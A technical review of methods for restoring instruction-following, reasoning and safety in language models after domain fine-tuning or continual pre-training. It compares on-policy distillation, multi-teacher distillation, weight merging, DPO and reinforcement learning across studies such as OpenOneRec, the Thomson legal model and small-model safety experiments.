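The company assistant kept its new knowledge, probably because the distillation prompts were general requests unrelated to the company, so the student's answers rarely needed to mention the company's documents. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the prompts and the newly learned skill were both mathematical. If the company's prompts had asked about internal projects unknown to the original Qwen3-8B, its scores would have pushed the student away from the right answers.

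This could be a problem when the domain and the lost skill overlap. A medical model may need to relearn how to follow instructions in medical conversations, but the original assistant lacks the new medical facts. Using general prompts would preserve those facts but might not fully restore instruction-following in medical conversations.

### Missing comparisons and later uses

The Thinking Machines experiment covers one model and one private set of documents, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly. Users of the guide supply their own damaged model, and its example now uses Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher. The team suggests alternating between training on new documents and repairing the model to keep an assistant up to date, but reports only one round.

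The experiment also has no DPO or RLHF run, so we can't tell whether distillation beats the standard forms of preference training. Chen and colleagues' GRPO results suggest that reinforcement learning with checkable instructions would have been competitive with distillation. A comparison with merging would also have been useful.

The closest replication comes from Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pailitao-MMSearch*, trained Qwen3 on about 800 million examples of product information and shopping behaviour, with a small share of general conversation as replay. Instruction-following, reasoning and conversation still declined noticeably. The team then used the original Qwen3 as an on-policy teacher for two million examples. Unlike Thinking Machines Lab, they kept training on the shopping tasks at the same time:

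$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\mu\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{student}}\,\|\,P_{\text{teacher}}\right)$$

The first term protects the shopping knowledge, the second restores general behaviour on general prompts, and μ sets the balance between them. Ye and colleagues report that this distillation stage recovered instruction-following, but the model they tested was an equal average of the weights from before and after it. Averaging halves the weight changes that distillation made and can itself affect these skills, so the result can't be credited to distillation alone.

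*OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) also describes using the original Qwen3 as an on-policy teacher after training a model to make recommendations. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) extends the idea to several teachers.

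## Medical, role-play and recommendation models: recovery that stays partial

Tianlei Chen, Jiao Ou and colleagues at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tried to repair two models that had lost general abilities. Their paper, *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, compares SFT with several forms of on-policy distillation. The Thinking Machines team never tried SFT on a damaged model.

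Fine-tuning, not CPT, had damaged both models. The team made the role-play model by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant with SFT on about 300,000 conversations drawn from novels. Intelligent Internet made the medical model, II-Medical-8B, by training Qwen3-8B with SFT and then reinforcement learning.

### Two teachers for one student

When the original assistant is the only teacher, distillation can erase what the student has learned since. Multi-teacher distillation adds a teacher for the domain:

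1. The student starts as the domain model. A frozen copy of that model serves as the domain teacher, and the original assistant serves as the general teacher.
2. The student answers a mixture of general and domain prompts.
3. The general teacher scores every token of the answers to general prompts, and the domain teacher does the same for domain prompts.
4. An update moves the student towards each teacher on that teacher's own kind of prompt.

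At the start, the student and the domain teacher are identical, so every token on a domain prompt scores zero. Only after training on general prompts has changed the student does the domain teacher pull it back toward its original behavior.

The team used about 10,000 prompts of each kind, with a public NVIDIA collection standing in for Qwen's unpublished training prompts. For the SFT repair, the two teachers wrote answers and the student imitated them. The shares below are shares of the IFEval loss recovered:

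| Model | Role-play: IFEval | Share | Role-play score | Medical: IFEval | Share | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 83.2 | – | 30.9 | 84.7 | – | 48.1 |
| Domain model | 67.7 | – | 41.1 | 49.0 | – | 54.5 |
| SFT on teacher answers | 76.0 | 54% | 40.3 | 48.6 | −1% | 53.8 |
| Plain multi-teacher distillation | 79.7 | 77% | 42.9 | 48.1 | −3% | 54.8 |
| The team's method | 80.4 | 82% | 45.0 | 59.9 | 31% | 54.7 |

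On the role-play model, SFT recovered about half of the loss and plain distillation about three quarters. The team's method scored only 0.7 points higher than plain distillation, a difference of four prompts that could easily be chance. On the medical model, SFT and plain distillation recovered nothing. Two refinements of on-policy distillation from earlier research did no better, and the team's method recovered less than a third of the loss.

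IFEval also overstates how well the role-play model recovered. The model's score on logic puzzles fell from 79.5% to 31.5% and returned to 76.3%, regaining 93% of the loss. In creative writing, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers, its score fell from 65.8 to 4.2 and returned only to 33.3, regaining 47% of the loss.

The repairs barely lowered the domain scores. SFT reduced each model's score by less than a point. The team's method even raised the role-play score four points above the domain teacher's, perhaps because playing a character well also requires general skills such as keeping track of a plot. Another Qwen model simulated and graded the conversations, but the ranking was the same when GPT-4o replaced it.

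The medical average covers only two multiple-choice exams. A follow-up, *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026), added PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. The medical model scored 73.8% on it before the repair and 68.8% after, below the original Qwen3-8B's 73.2%. So the repair reduced some medical ability, and the two-exam average didn't show this loss.

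### Conflicting gradients and diluted signals

Chen, Ou and colleagues propose two reasons why plain multi-teacher distillation recovers too little. One is that the training signals from the two teachers conflict. A gradient gives the change a training example would make to each weight, and plain distillation averages the gradients from general and domain prompts in every update. Suppose that, for two weights, the general prompts would produce changes of (3, 1) and the domain prompts (−2, 1). The average is (0.5, 1), so the first weight barely moves.

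The dot product measures this conflict. It multiplies the two changes for each weight and adds the results, here 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5. A negative total means the gradients point in broadly opposite directions. During plain distillation, the dot products were mostly negative for both models, but some conflict is built into the method because the domain teacher's only role is to undo the student's movement away from the domain model.

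The other proposed reason is dilution. On many prompts, the student and the teacher already nearly agree. The gradients from answers to these prompts are small and point in scattered directions, and averaging them with the rest weakens the useful signal.

To reduce conflict, the team's method takes three steps on general prompts and then one on domain prompts, never mixing the two in one step. To reduce dilution, it ranks the answers in a batch by how much teacher and student differ, and keeps the fewest answers that together account for 80% of the total difference. If five answers have differences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, it keeps the first two. For general prompts, the difference is the average absolute value of an answer's token scores, while for domain prompts only the positive scores count towards the total. The method also doubles the teacher's scores on the selected general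 answers.

To check whether selection gives a clearer signal, the team measured how well the gradients agreed. With g_i for the gradient from answer i, their measure is

$$\text{coherence}=\frac{\left\|\sum_i g_i\right\|}{\sum_i\left\|g_i\right\|}$$

Coherence is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. The selected answers usually scored higher than the full batch, but a smaller set tends to score higher anyway. For n unrelated gradients of equal length, coherence is about 1/√n, so keeping a random half would raise it by roughly 40%. The gain was largest for role-play prompts, where the method kept the fewest answers. A comparison with random sets of the same size would have been more informative.

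### Most of the medical gain came from the ratio of prompts

The team also removed the parts of the method one after another. The rows below build it up again, and the general averages cover nine tests, including IFEval:

| Version | Role-play: IFEval | General average | Role-play score | Medical: IFEval | General average | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 79.7 | 43.8 | 42.9 | 48.1 | 42.3 | 54.8 |
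| Three general prompts to one domain prompt, mixed | 78.2 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| Same ratio, in alternating steps | 78.0 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 58.2 | 44.6 | 54.6 |
| With doubled scores | 77.6 | 47.2 | 43.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 | 54.6 |
| With selection (full method) | 80.4 | 49.1 | 45.0 | 59.9 | 45.8 | 54.7 |

On the medical model, the full method scored 11.8 points higher than plain distillation on IFEval. Using three general prompts for every domain prompt, still mixed in the same update, was enough to gain ten of those points. Plain distillation presumably used equal numbers of each, since the two prompt sets were the same size. A ten-point gain is surprisingly large for raising the general share from half to three quarters, and repeat runs would help confirm it.

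Separating the steps then added only 0.2 points, or one prompt. Small steps taken in turn have nearly the same total effect as averaged ones, so alternating can't remove a real conflict between the teachers. It still raised the medical model's general average by 1.4 points, so it may help with other skills. Selection improved every average but changed medical IFEval by less than two points.

The ratio of general to domain steps didn't help the role-play model's IFEval score. In a separate test on that model, the team compared one, three and five general steps per domain step. IFEval scores stayed between 79.5% and 80.4%, and three general steps gave the best role-play score.

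### Why the medical model resisted

The medical model was harder to repair in these experiments, but they weren't designed to find out why. The two models differ in size, domain and training history, so any explanation is partly conjecture.

The medical model had lost more than twice as many IFEval points, and its training may have moved its weights much further from the original. According to the model card, Intelligent Internet trained *II-Medical-8B* on 555,000 SFT examples for eight epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005. The Kuaishou repair took 120 steps at a twenty-fifth of that rate.

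Some evidence suggests that the distance between student and teacher matters. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers on mathematics and programming. When the teacher was the student after further reinforcement learning, distillation closed 71% to 77% of the gap in test scores. With larger teachers, it closed only 13% to 48%, and training stalled while student and teacher still differed considerably.

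They also proved that distillation works when the teacher's weights are close enough to the student's. Under idealised training with very small steps, and for a limited time, the disagreement L satisfies

$$L(t)\le e^{-\delta t}L(0)+E(\delta)+O\left(\rho^3+\frac{\rho^4}{\delta}\right)$$

Here t is training time, ρ is the distance between the two sets of weights, and δ is a cut-off for learning speed. E(δ) is the part of the original disagreement that the student learns more slowly than δ. The last term is an error that grows no faster than the expression in brackets. This error is small when the teacher is nearby, and most of the disagreement fades, but it can be large enough to make the guarantee useless when the teacher is distant.

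In the successful runs, the teacher's weights differed from the student's by 0.03% and 0.5%, and 200 steps of distillation never moved a student by more than 0.1%. If medical training moved Qwen3-8B's weights much further than this, 120 steps may have been too few. Neither Kuaishou paper reports how far the weights moved, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test a model damaged by domain training.

The medical model's reinforcement learning seems a less likely cause. Intelligent Internet ran it at a fiftieth of the SFT learning rate, and it raised the average on ten medical tests only from 68.8% to 70.5%. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to preserve older skills better than SFT does. Li and colleagues showed with their small mathematics model that earlier reinforcement learning doesn't make a model immune to distillation. Intelligent Internet also evaluated a version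 with SFT alone, but the model card reports only medical scores. Running IFEval on that version would show which stage caused the damage.

The general prompts may also have been a poor match for the lost skill. The team sampled 10,000 prompts from the NVIDIA collection in proportion to its contents, so about 80% were science questions and only about 290 were chat. Thinking Machines Lab instead used a collection built for chat and instructions. Li and colleagues found that prompts from the teacher's own post-training brought the student closer to the teacher, though the student's answers became less varied. But the role-play model regained most of its IFEval score with the same general prompts, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation.

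### A better result with the same teacher

In the follow-up by Liu and colleagues, the medical model recovered further. They again used Qwen3-8B as the general teacher and 10,000 prompts from the NVIDIA collection, leaving out its small share of tool-use prompts. The medical model's IFEval score rose from 49.0% to 71.5%, recovering 63% of the loss. Its average on three medical tests stayed at 61.0%. The paper names an earlier Intelligent Internet model as the starting point, but the size and scores match II-Medical-8B.

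Their method changes which answers and tokens the student learns from. The student writes one ordinary answer to each medical or general prompt and three more at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. This lets the teacher encourage more of the tokens that the student underrates. Training keeps an extra answer only if its positive token scores average at least as high as the ordinary answer's.

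The method also drops many updates that would discourage good tokens. Suppose the teacher considers four words equally suitable and gives each a probability of 0.25, while the student gives one of them 0.4. If the student writes that word, its score is log(0.25/0.4), or about −0.47, and ordinary distillation makes it less likely. This is correct if the aim is to copy the teacher's probabilities exactly, but the word itself is perfectly good. Liu and colleagues measure how suitable the teacher finds a token with

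$$q=\exp\left(\min\left(\log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)+H,\,0\right)\right)$$

where H is the entropy of the teacher's prediction. The measure is 1 for any token at least as likely as is typical for that prediction, and falls towards 0 for less likely ones. An update that encourages a token survives with probability q, and one that discourages it with probability 1 − q. In the example, H is log 4, so q is 1 and the update never happens. On the role-play model, the filter kept 82% of the encouraging updates and only 10% of the discouraging ones.

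It isn't clear how much of the medical gain came from these changes. The run also generated nearly four times as many answers as the earlier one, and the team didn't test plain distillation on the medical model with that many. They ran that control only on the role-play model, with eight answers per prompt. Plain distillation rose from 78.0% to 80.2% on IFEval, and the new method reached 81.0%, so about three quarters of the improvement on that test came from generating more answers.

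The medical model's losses were also uneven. On IFBench, the harder test of checkable constraints, it scored 22.4%, slightly above the original's 21.1%. The original's low score left little room for a drop, but the 36-point drop on IFEval was still measured on one particular set of constraints.

### OpenOneRec: repairing a model after CPT

Another Kuaishou group did start with continual pre-training. *OpenOneRec Technical Report* describes a family of models that recommend videos, advertisements and products. The group built them from Qwen3 assistants and represented each item by three special tokens, so that a model could predict a user's next item as it predicts the next word. The training had four stages:

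1. CPT. The group first trained only the weights for the new item tokens, then all the weights, on a mixture of recommendation data and general text. The larger dataset had 130 billion tokens.
2. SFT on recommendation tasks, general instructions and reasoning problems.
3. On-policy distillation on 200,000 general questions, with the original Qwen3 as the only teacher.
4. GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the right item appeared in the answer and 0 otherwise.

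The group reports that CPT weakened instruction-following and reasoning even though the data included a good deal of general text, and that SFT revived them. It gives no scores from before SFT, so the share that SFT recovered is unknown. The later scores show that SFT left large gaps. These are for the model with 8 billion weights and the larger dataset, when it reasons before answering:

| Test | Original Qwen3-8B | After SFT | After distillation | After GRPO | Gap closed by distillation |
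|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 85.8 | 61.7 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 62% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.7 | 90.8 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.2 | 51.0 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 72% |
| Programming | 54.8 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 15% |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 72.4 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 52.0 | 8% |

SFT on a mixture that included general instructions still left the model 24 points below the original on IFEval. Distillation closed most of that gap and most of the gap in mathematics, but did little for programming or MMLU-Pro. The group attributes the shortfall to the limited variety and quality of its general data. However, distillation closed about half of the MMLU-Pro gap when the model answered without reasoning first, so the knowledge had not simply disappeared.

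After SFT, Qwen3 also often ignored the prompt tag that lets users switch off its reasoning. Some test scores concealed this failure, and on one mathematics test the unwanted reasoning raised the model's score above the original's. Distillation, for which the group had added the tags to some prompts at random, largely corrected the problem.

The new item tokens made distillation harder because the original Qwen3 had not been trained on them. If the student generated one in answer to a general question, the group set the teacher's probability for it to near zero and cut the answer off there. Discarding such answers instead would have removed the penalty for item tokens, and the student could have generated them more and more often until training collapsed.

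The repair made recommendations worse. The measure was the share of items a user later chose that were among the model's 32 suggestions. Distillation cut this share from 9.3% to 6.0% for advertisements and from 5.3% to 3.3% for products. GRPO then raised both to slightly above their levels before distillation. The two-teacher experiments had no comparable drop, which suggests that a domain teacher is useful, though the domains are too different for a direct comparison.

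GRPO then reversed part of the recovery in general abilities. When the model answered without reasoning first, its IFEval score fell from 76.9% to 71.0% and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.3% to 45.2%. The training included a KL penalty meant to keep the model close to its state after distillation, but the prompts were about recommendations, so the penalty didn't directly constrain its answers to general requests.

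## Thomson: a 397-billion-parameter legal and tax model

Thomson, a model much larger than OpenOneRec's, went through a similar sequence and finished with a higher instruction-following score than it started with. Thomson Reuters, which publishes the legal database Westlaw, released it in August 2026. Chen, Parker and colleagues (*Thomson*, 2026) built it from Qwen3.5-397B, an instruction-tuned model with 397 billion weights. They adjusted the model's values, ran CPT on legal, tax and news text, and merged the result with the model from before CPT. They then ran two stages of DPO and two of reinforcement learning. They also put a 35-billion-weight Qwen3.6 model through nearly the same sequence.

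The larger model's instruction-following score rose from 85.6 to 91.4, so the whole sequence can produce a model that follows instructions well. However, the team gives no score for the model straight after CPT or after merging, so we can't calculate what share of the loss was recovered or how much DPO or reinforcement learning repaired.

### Changing the model's values first

Before any domain training, the team worked with Imperial College London to make Snowdon, a version of Qwen. They wanted its answers on contested political topics to follow the Public AI Constitution, a published set of principles, rather than the values from Qwen's original training.

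They began by editing the weights directly. They recorded the model's internal activations as it read prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour, and again as it read neutral prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v. To weaken that direction in the output of a weight matrix W, they added

$$\Delta W=b\,(v^{\top}W),\qquad v^{\top}b=-\lambda$$

where λ is the fraction to remove. The usual choice is b = −λv, but many other vectors remove the same fraction. The team chose the one that should disturb the model's other predictions least. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), and the model's predictions are four times as sensitive to the second number as to the first. With λ = 1, the usual b is (−0.6, −0.8), while the team's method gives about (−1.15, −0.38). Both remove the direction completely, but the second makes most of its change where it does less harm.

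A single pass of DPO then trained the model to prefer revised answers to its original ones. Experts corrected or rewrote some answers to fit the constitution, and other language models rewrote more in the same way. Snowdon scored 85.3% for political neutrality, compared with 51.5% for Qwen.

### Continual pre-training and the merge

The team worked with the data company DatologyAI to select 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion. The mixture had three roughly equal parts: company documents, rewritten versions of those documents, and general replay data. The replay data contained web text, mathematics, code, multilingual text and a small amount of instruction-style material. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) omits the replay data when it describes this stage as training exclusively on company content.

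The rewriting turned documents into instructions and other formats closer to the tasks a model sees in post-training. Chen and colleagues hoped this would make CPT differ less from the assistant's earlier training. Padmanabhan and colleagues had found that training on rephrased news did more damage than training on the original passages, but their rephrasing didn't turn the text into tasks.

CPT still damaged general skills. LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training each reduced the damage but weakened domain learning by a similar amount. After post-training, none of these versions did better on domain or general tests than a model trained without CPT.

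They therefore averaged the weights from before and after CPT. They varied the learning rate and the amount of text, each over a tenfold range, and merged each model at several ratios. All the merged models then received the same amount of post-training. Aggressive CPT followed by a merge that kept a smaller share of the CPT weights gave the best combined results on domain and general tests. With strong enough CPT, the merged model also beat one trained without CPT. The paper shows these results only as standardised scores in a chart and doesn't give the final merge ratio.

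Chen and colleagues considered merging necessary. They acknowledge that more post-training on general data could also restore lost skills, but say that more damage requires more training. Merging left DPO and reinforcement learning with less to repair. The team also tested an extra training stage to restore the model's handling of long documents, which CPT had weakened, but dropped it because merging, DPO and reinforcement learning were largely sufficient.

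### DPO without a separate fine-tuning stage

The team ran no separate SFT stage after CPT. They had found that SFT could quickly damage general abilities, even with a broad data mixture. This agrees with CapTrack, the earlier study by Thede and colleagues at the same company, in which SFT did more harm than DPO.

However, the model still learned from example answers. The CPT mixture contained some instruction-style material, and the DPO loss included an SFT term:

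$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\bar h(x,y_w)-\bar h(x,y_l)\right]\right)+\alpha_c\,L_{\text{SFT}}(x,y_w)\right]$$

$$\bar h(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Standard DPO adds up the log-ratios of an answer's tokens, which gives long answers more influence. If every token has a log-ratio of 0.01, the total is 5 for a 500-token answer and 0.5 for a 50-token one, while the average is 0.01 for both.

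The SFT term keeps preferred answers from losing probability, and its weight α_c depends on the dataset. The weight is large where facts or format must be exactly right, and small or zero for things like style and refusals, where many answers could be equally good. Thomson's training still includes SFT through this term, so it is evidence only that a team can do without a separate SFT stage.

The first DPO stage included data meant to restore skills that the value changes and CPT had weakened. The team took general prompts on mathematics, science, safety, instructions and other languages from NVIDIA's public collections. Several open models answered each prompt, and a judge from a different model family ranked the answers. The top-ranked answer became the preferred one, and the rejected one was either the runner-up or the answer from the model in training, if that answer ranked third or lower.

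Other pairs came from company documents. A language model wrote questions answerable from a document, and a judge with access to that document compared the candidate answers. This let the judge reject an answer that sounded convincing but contradicted the document.

The team used an automated search to set the proportions of these datasets, testing mixtures on the small model instead of the large one to save compute. The best mixture for the small model would have done worse on the large model than a hand-picked one, so they finished the search on the large model.

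After the DPO stage, CapTrack scores rose by 9.1% for multilingual ability, 5.1% for reasoning and 4.5% for safety, but fell by 3.3% for writing and 2.9% for coding. The group of tests that includes IFEval and FollowBench fell by 0.3%. That group also covers other skills, such as tool use, so its score could hide a gain in instruction-following. Still, it is the paper's closest measurement of DPO's effect on that skill, and it gives no sign of a large recovery. Merging may already have restored most of what CPT had damaged.

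The second DPO stage, used only on the large model, taught it to write research reports using search tools. The team stopped recorded research sessions at important decisions and had several models continue from the same point. Where the next step should have been a search, the preferred continuation used the search tool, while the rejected one answered from memory, often citing invented web addresses. The team made one pass through this data, with a lower learning rate and a stronger constraint to stay close to the reference model, to preserve what the model had learned in the first stage.

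### Reinforcement learning with many rewards

Reinforcement learning also had two stages. The first trained the model on single responses, and the second on complete research tasks with many searches. The team used an algorithm similar to GRPO, without the KL penalty.

Thomson's training used about 25 rewards, two of which measured instruction-following directly. For one, a program checked whether an answer met its constraints. For the other, a language model received a list of the constraints in an expert's request and marked each as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated. OpenOneRec's GRPO stage had no such reward, which may be why its instruction-following declined.

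The reward for factual support shows how detailed the scoring was. A judge splits a report into separate claims and checks each against the sources cited in its paragraph. A supported claim earns 1 and a partly supported one 0.5. A claim without a citation earns 0.1, a claim with an irrelevant citation 0.05, and a contradicted claim nothing. A report with six supported claims, one partly supported, two uncited and one with an irrelevant citation would score

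$$\frac{6\times1+0.5+2\times0.1+0.05}{10}=0.675$$

During the first stage, the share of the small model's claims supported by their citations rose from 47% to 65%, and the share without citations fell from 13% to about 1%. The share contradicted by the sources hardly changed.

Most of the rewards relied on language models as judges, which can give the same answer different scores on different attempts. The team therefore had each judge score the same answers repeatedly and compared two variances:

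$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat scores of one answer}}}$$

They rejected a judge's setup if random variation obscured the differences between answers. This check measures only a judge's consistency, so they also compared its scores with experts' preferences.

### Instruction-following rose on only one of two tests

The headline instruction-following score combines IFEval and FollowBench, and on IFEval alone Thomson did slightly worse than the original model:

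| Model | Combined score | IFEval | FollowBench (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.6 | 91.4 | 79.8 |
| Snowdon, large | 87.3 | 92.4 | 82.2 |
| Thomson, large | 91.4 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 85.6 | 91.1 | 80.1 |
| Thomson, small | 86.1 | 91.0 | 81.2 |

The last column assumes that the combined score is a plain average, as it is for other categories in the paper. The 1.5-point drop on IFEval is only slightly larger than the score's standard error, so it could be due to chance. The FollowBench gain of about 13 points is too large to be chance, but a language model gave each answer a single overall rating for compliance. The team also monitored results on the same FollowBench examples during development. They didn't train on those examples, but may have favoured training choices that did well on them.

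The small model's score barely changed on IFEval and rose only about one point on FollowBench, so the recipe doesn't reliably produce a large gain. The safest conclusion is that both Thomson models follow instructions about as well as the originals, and the large one may be better at layered requests like those in FollowBench.

### Was forgetting almost eliminated?

Chen and colleagues describe their method as "almost completely eliminating the forgetting problem" of narrow domain adaptation. These are the scores for domain and general skills, in percent:

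| Category | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson, large | Qwen3.6-35B | Thomson, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 77.3 | 82.6 |
| General average | 73.5 | 76.7 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| Several languages | 77.6 | 78.4 | 73.1 | 71.9 |
| Writing | 77.9 | 80.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
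| Reasoning | 66.6 | 68.4 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| General agent tasks | 85.5 | 89.1 | 80.3 | 85.8 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 39.8 | 37.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 | 87.5 | 86.7 |

The domain gains were largest in practical work. On the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model carries out legal tasks with tools, the large model's score rose from 70.6% to 85.7%. On a set of Swiss law exam questions, its score barely changed, going from 83.5% to 82.9%.

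Most general skills survived, but the average probably overstates the large model's improvement. The original Qwen scored 53.0% on long documents, far below the much smaller Qwen3.6. Snowdon scored 74.6% before any domain training. A brief adjustment of political values is unlikely to have taught the model to read long documents, so something may have gone wrong when the team tested the original. Without this category, the general average rose by only 0.9 points, from 76.0% to 76.9%.

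The paper reports mild forgetting only in coding. Most of the large model's drop in coding came from a test of 89 terminal tasks, where its score fell from 54.0% to 48.3%. That is about five tasks and could be chance, although the small model's score fell by a similar amount. Both drops had appeared by the Snowdon stage, so CPT probably wasn't the main cause.

The large model's factuality fell by 2.5 points, a drop the paper doesn't count as forgetting. Its recall of facts and its ability to spot contradictions between documents were almost unchanged, so the drop may come from questions that the supplied text can't answer, where the model should say that the answer is unknown. The loss is small compared with most of the other projects, but it matters for a legal assistant.

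### What the change of values cost

The clearest evidence of repair concerns the damage that appeared in Snowdon. The team tested the original model, Snowdon and the finished Thomson, so we can calculate how much of each loss the later stages recovered. These figures are for the large model:

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety under adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 | 85% |
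| Factual support, legal research | 85 | 71 | 83 | 86% |
| Factual support, tax research | 83 | 67 | 80 | 81% |
| Factual support, news research | 83 | 64 | 82 | 95% |
| Legal robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | 74% |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | −33% |

Chen and colleagues present factual support as one of Thomson's largest improvements over Snowdon, but it only partly recovered to the original Qwen's level. Thomson's legal reports were more complete than the original Qwen's, at 87% compared with 82%.

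Snowdon's safety results depend heavily on the test. The paper reports that adjusting the values lowered the refusal rate for unsafe requests by only 0.8 points. FriendliAI, which hosts the small Snowdon model, gives refusal rates of 98.5% before the change and 97.8% after. The larger safety test has 11,167 prompts, many disguised or reworded to get around a model's safeguards, and also covers privacy, invented facts and other risks. On this test, the small Snowdon's score fell by 1.5 points and the large one's by 17.

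The large Snowdon's score fell most in reliable information, from 94.7% to 65.2%, and in fairness and the handling of political viewpoints, from 97.8% to 72.4%. Its score for harmful content fell from 93.4% to 74.8%. The paper doesn't explain why the large model's scores fell so much more than the small one's. The large Snowdon had the lowest safety score of the five large models the team tested, although the company's technology chief said the adjustment had made the model "safe to use", according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*.

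The later training addressed safety directly, with preference pairs in DPO and a reward in reinforcement learning. Thomson regained most of the lost points, but the paper doesn't separate the effects of the two methods. A language model graded all the answers, and the team didn't check its grades against human judgments.

The robustness score combines two legal tests. In the first, the model must notice that a question lacks essential facts. Thomson scored 57.9% and the original model 52.7%. In the second, a user asks for an argument that relies on an overruled case, and the model should refuse or explain the problem. If the combined score is a plain average, the original responded correctly about 81% of the time on this second test, Snowdon 33%, and Thomson 63%. A model that follows a lawyer's instructions too readily can fail this second test while doing well on FollowBench.

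### Who tested it, and what it cost

Thomson Reuters ran nearly all these tests itself. It says academic partners are carrying out independent benchmarking, and it has released the small model's weights so that others can test it.

*AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a separate benchmark since updated to include Thomson, tests whether models can find the sentences in court opinions that experts marked as legal reasoning. Thomson was right about 36.5% of the sentences it selected, compared with Snowdon's 24.8%, but found fewer of the experts' sentences (64.3% against 76.0%). A Qwen model did better than Thomson on both measures. *AnnoCaseLaw* also cautions that Thomson's gain over Snowdon can't be credited to legal training alone, because the later stages included other material.

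In the company's own blind study, 35 legal editors compared answers to about 3,000 requests. They preferred Thomson to each of five rival systems in 53% to 62% of comparisons, and preferred the rival in 29% to 33%. But Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the rivals could search only the web, so the study compared whole products rather than models.

The final training run for the large model cost less than $450,000 in computing. It took 87,842 processor-hours, of which CPT used 41%, reinforcement learning 57% and the two DPO stages together about 1%. At the same hourly price, DPO cost about $5,000, not counting creating the preference pairs and searching for the best mixture. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues say most of that paid for reusable research and engineering.

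## Small models and safety: whether DPO brings refusals back

In tests by Chen and colleagues, the large Snowdon model followed instructions slightly better than the original Qwen but scored 17 points lower on safety. A domain model that follows instructions again may therefore still answer harmful requests that the original assistant would have refused. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, tried three ways of keeping or restoring refusals, including DPO. On average, none of them worked in the two models that refused harmful requests to begin with.

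### Three small models in medicine, law and finance

Paramkusham used LoRA to fine-tune three instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 (2.6 billion weights), Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion) and TinyLlama (1.1 billion), each on about 9,500 medical examples, 15,000 legal ones or 15,000 financial ones. The study did not include CPT. Each run used three random seeds. Adding misleading statements to the training data in a second set of runs made no consistent difference.

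To measure safety, Paramkusham gave each model 200 harmful requests, and a program searched the start of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot". TruthfulQA measured truthfulness. These are the averages for the ordinary training data, in percent:

| Model | Test | Original | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Harmful requests not refused | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
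| | TruthfulQA | 53.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | Harmful requests not refused | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| | TruthfulQA | 43.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| TinyLlama | Harmful requests not refused | 100 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| | TruthfulQA | 37.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 | 35.5 |

Across both kinds of training data, the share of harmful requests that Gemma and Llama failed to refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points after domain training, or six to seven requests out of 200. Several of the individual changes are no larger than the differences between seeds, but Gemma's ten-point rise after medical training is clearly larger. Llama became slightly more truthful after legal and financial training but refused slightly less, so truthfulness and refusal have to be measured separately.

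The first version of the paper reported that Llama failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests after legal training. The correct figure was 10%. The program used to detect refusals recognised only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals in which the model wrote "I can't" with a curly one.

### What DPO, replay and merging did

Paramkusham used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between assistant answers, for all three methods. DPO trained the domain-trained model for one pass over 5,000 preference pairs, with the original assistant as the intended reference. Replay trained a new adapter on the domain examples mixed with up to 5,000 preferred answers. Merging trained a separate safety adapter on 10,000 preferred answers and added half of its weight changes to the domain adapter.

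The table gives the change in percentage points compared with domain training alone:

| Method | Harmful requests not refused, Gemma and Llama | TruthfulQA, Gemma and Llama | Harmful requests not refused, TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Replay | +9.6 | −0.5 | −5.3 |
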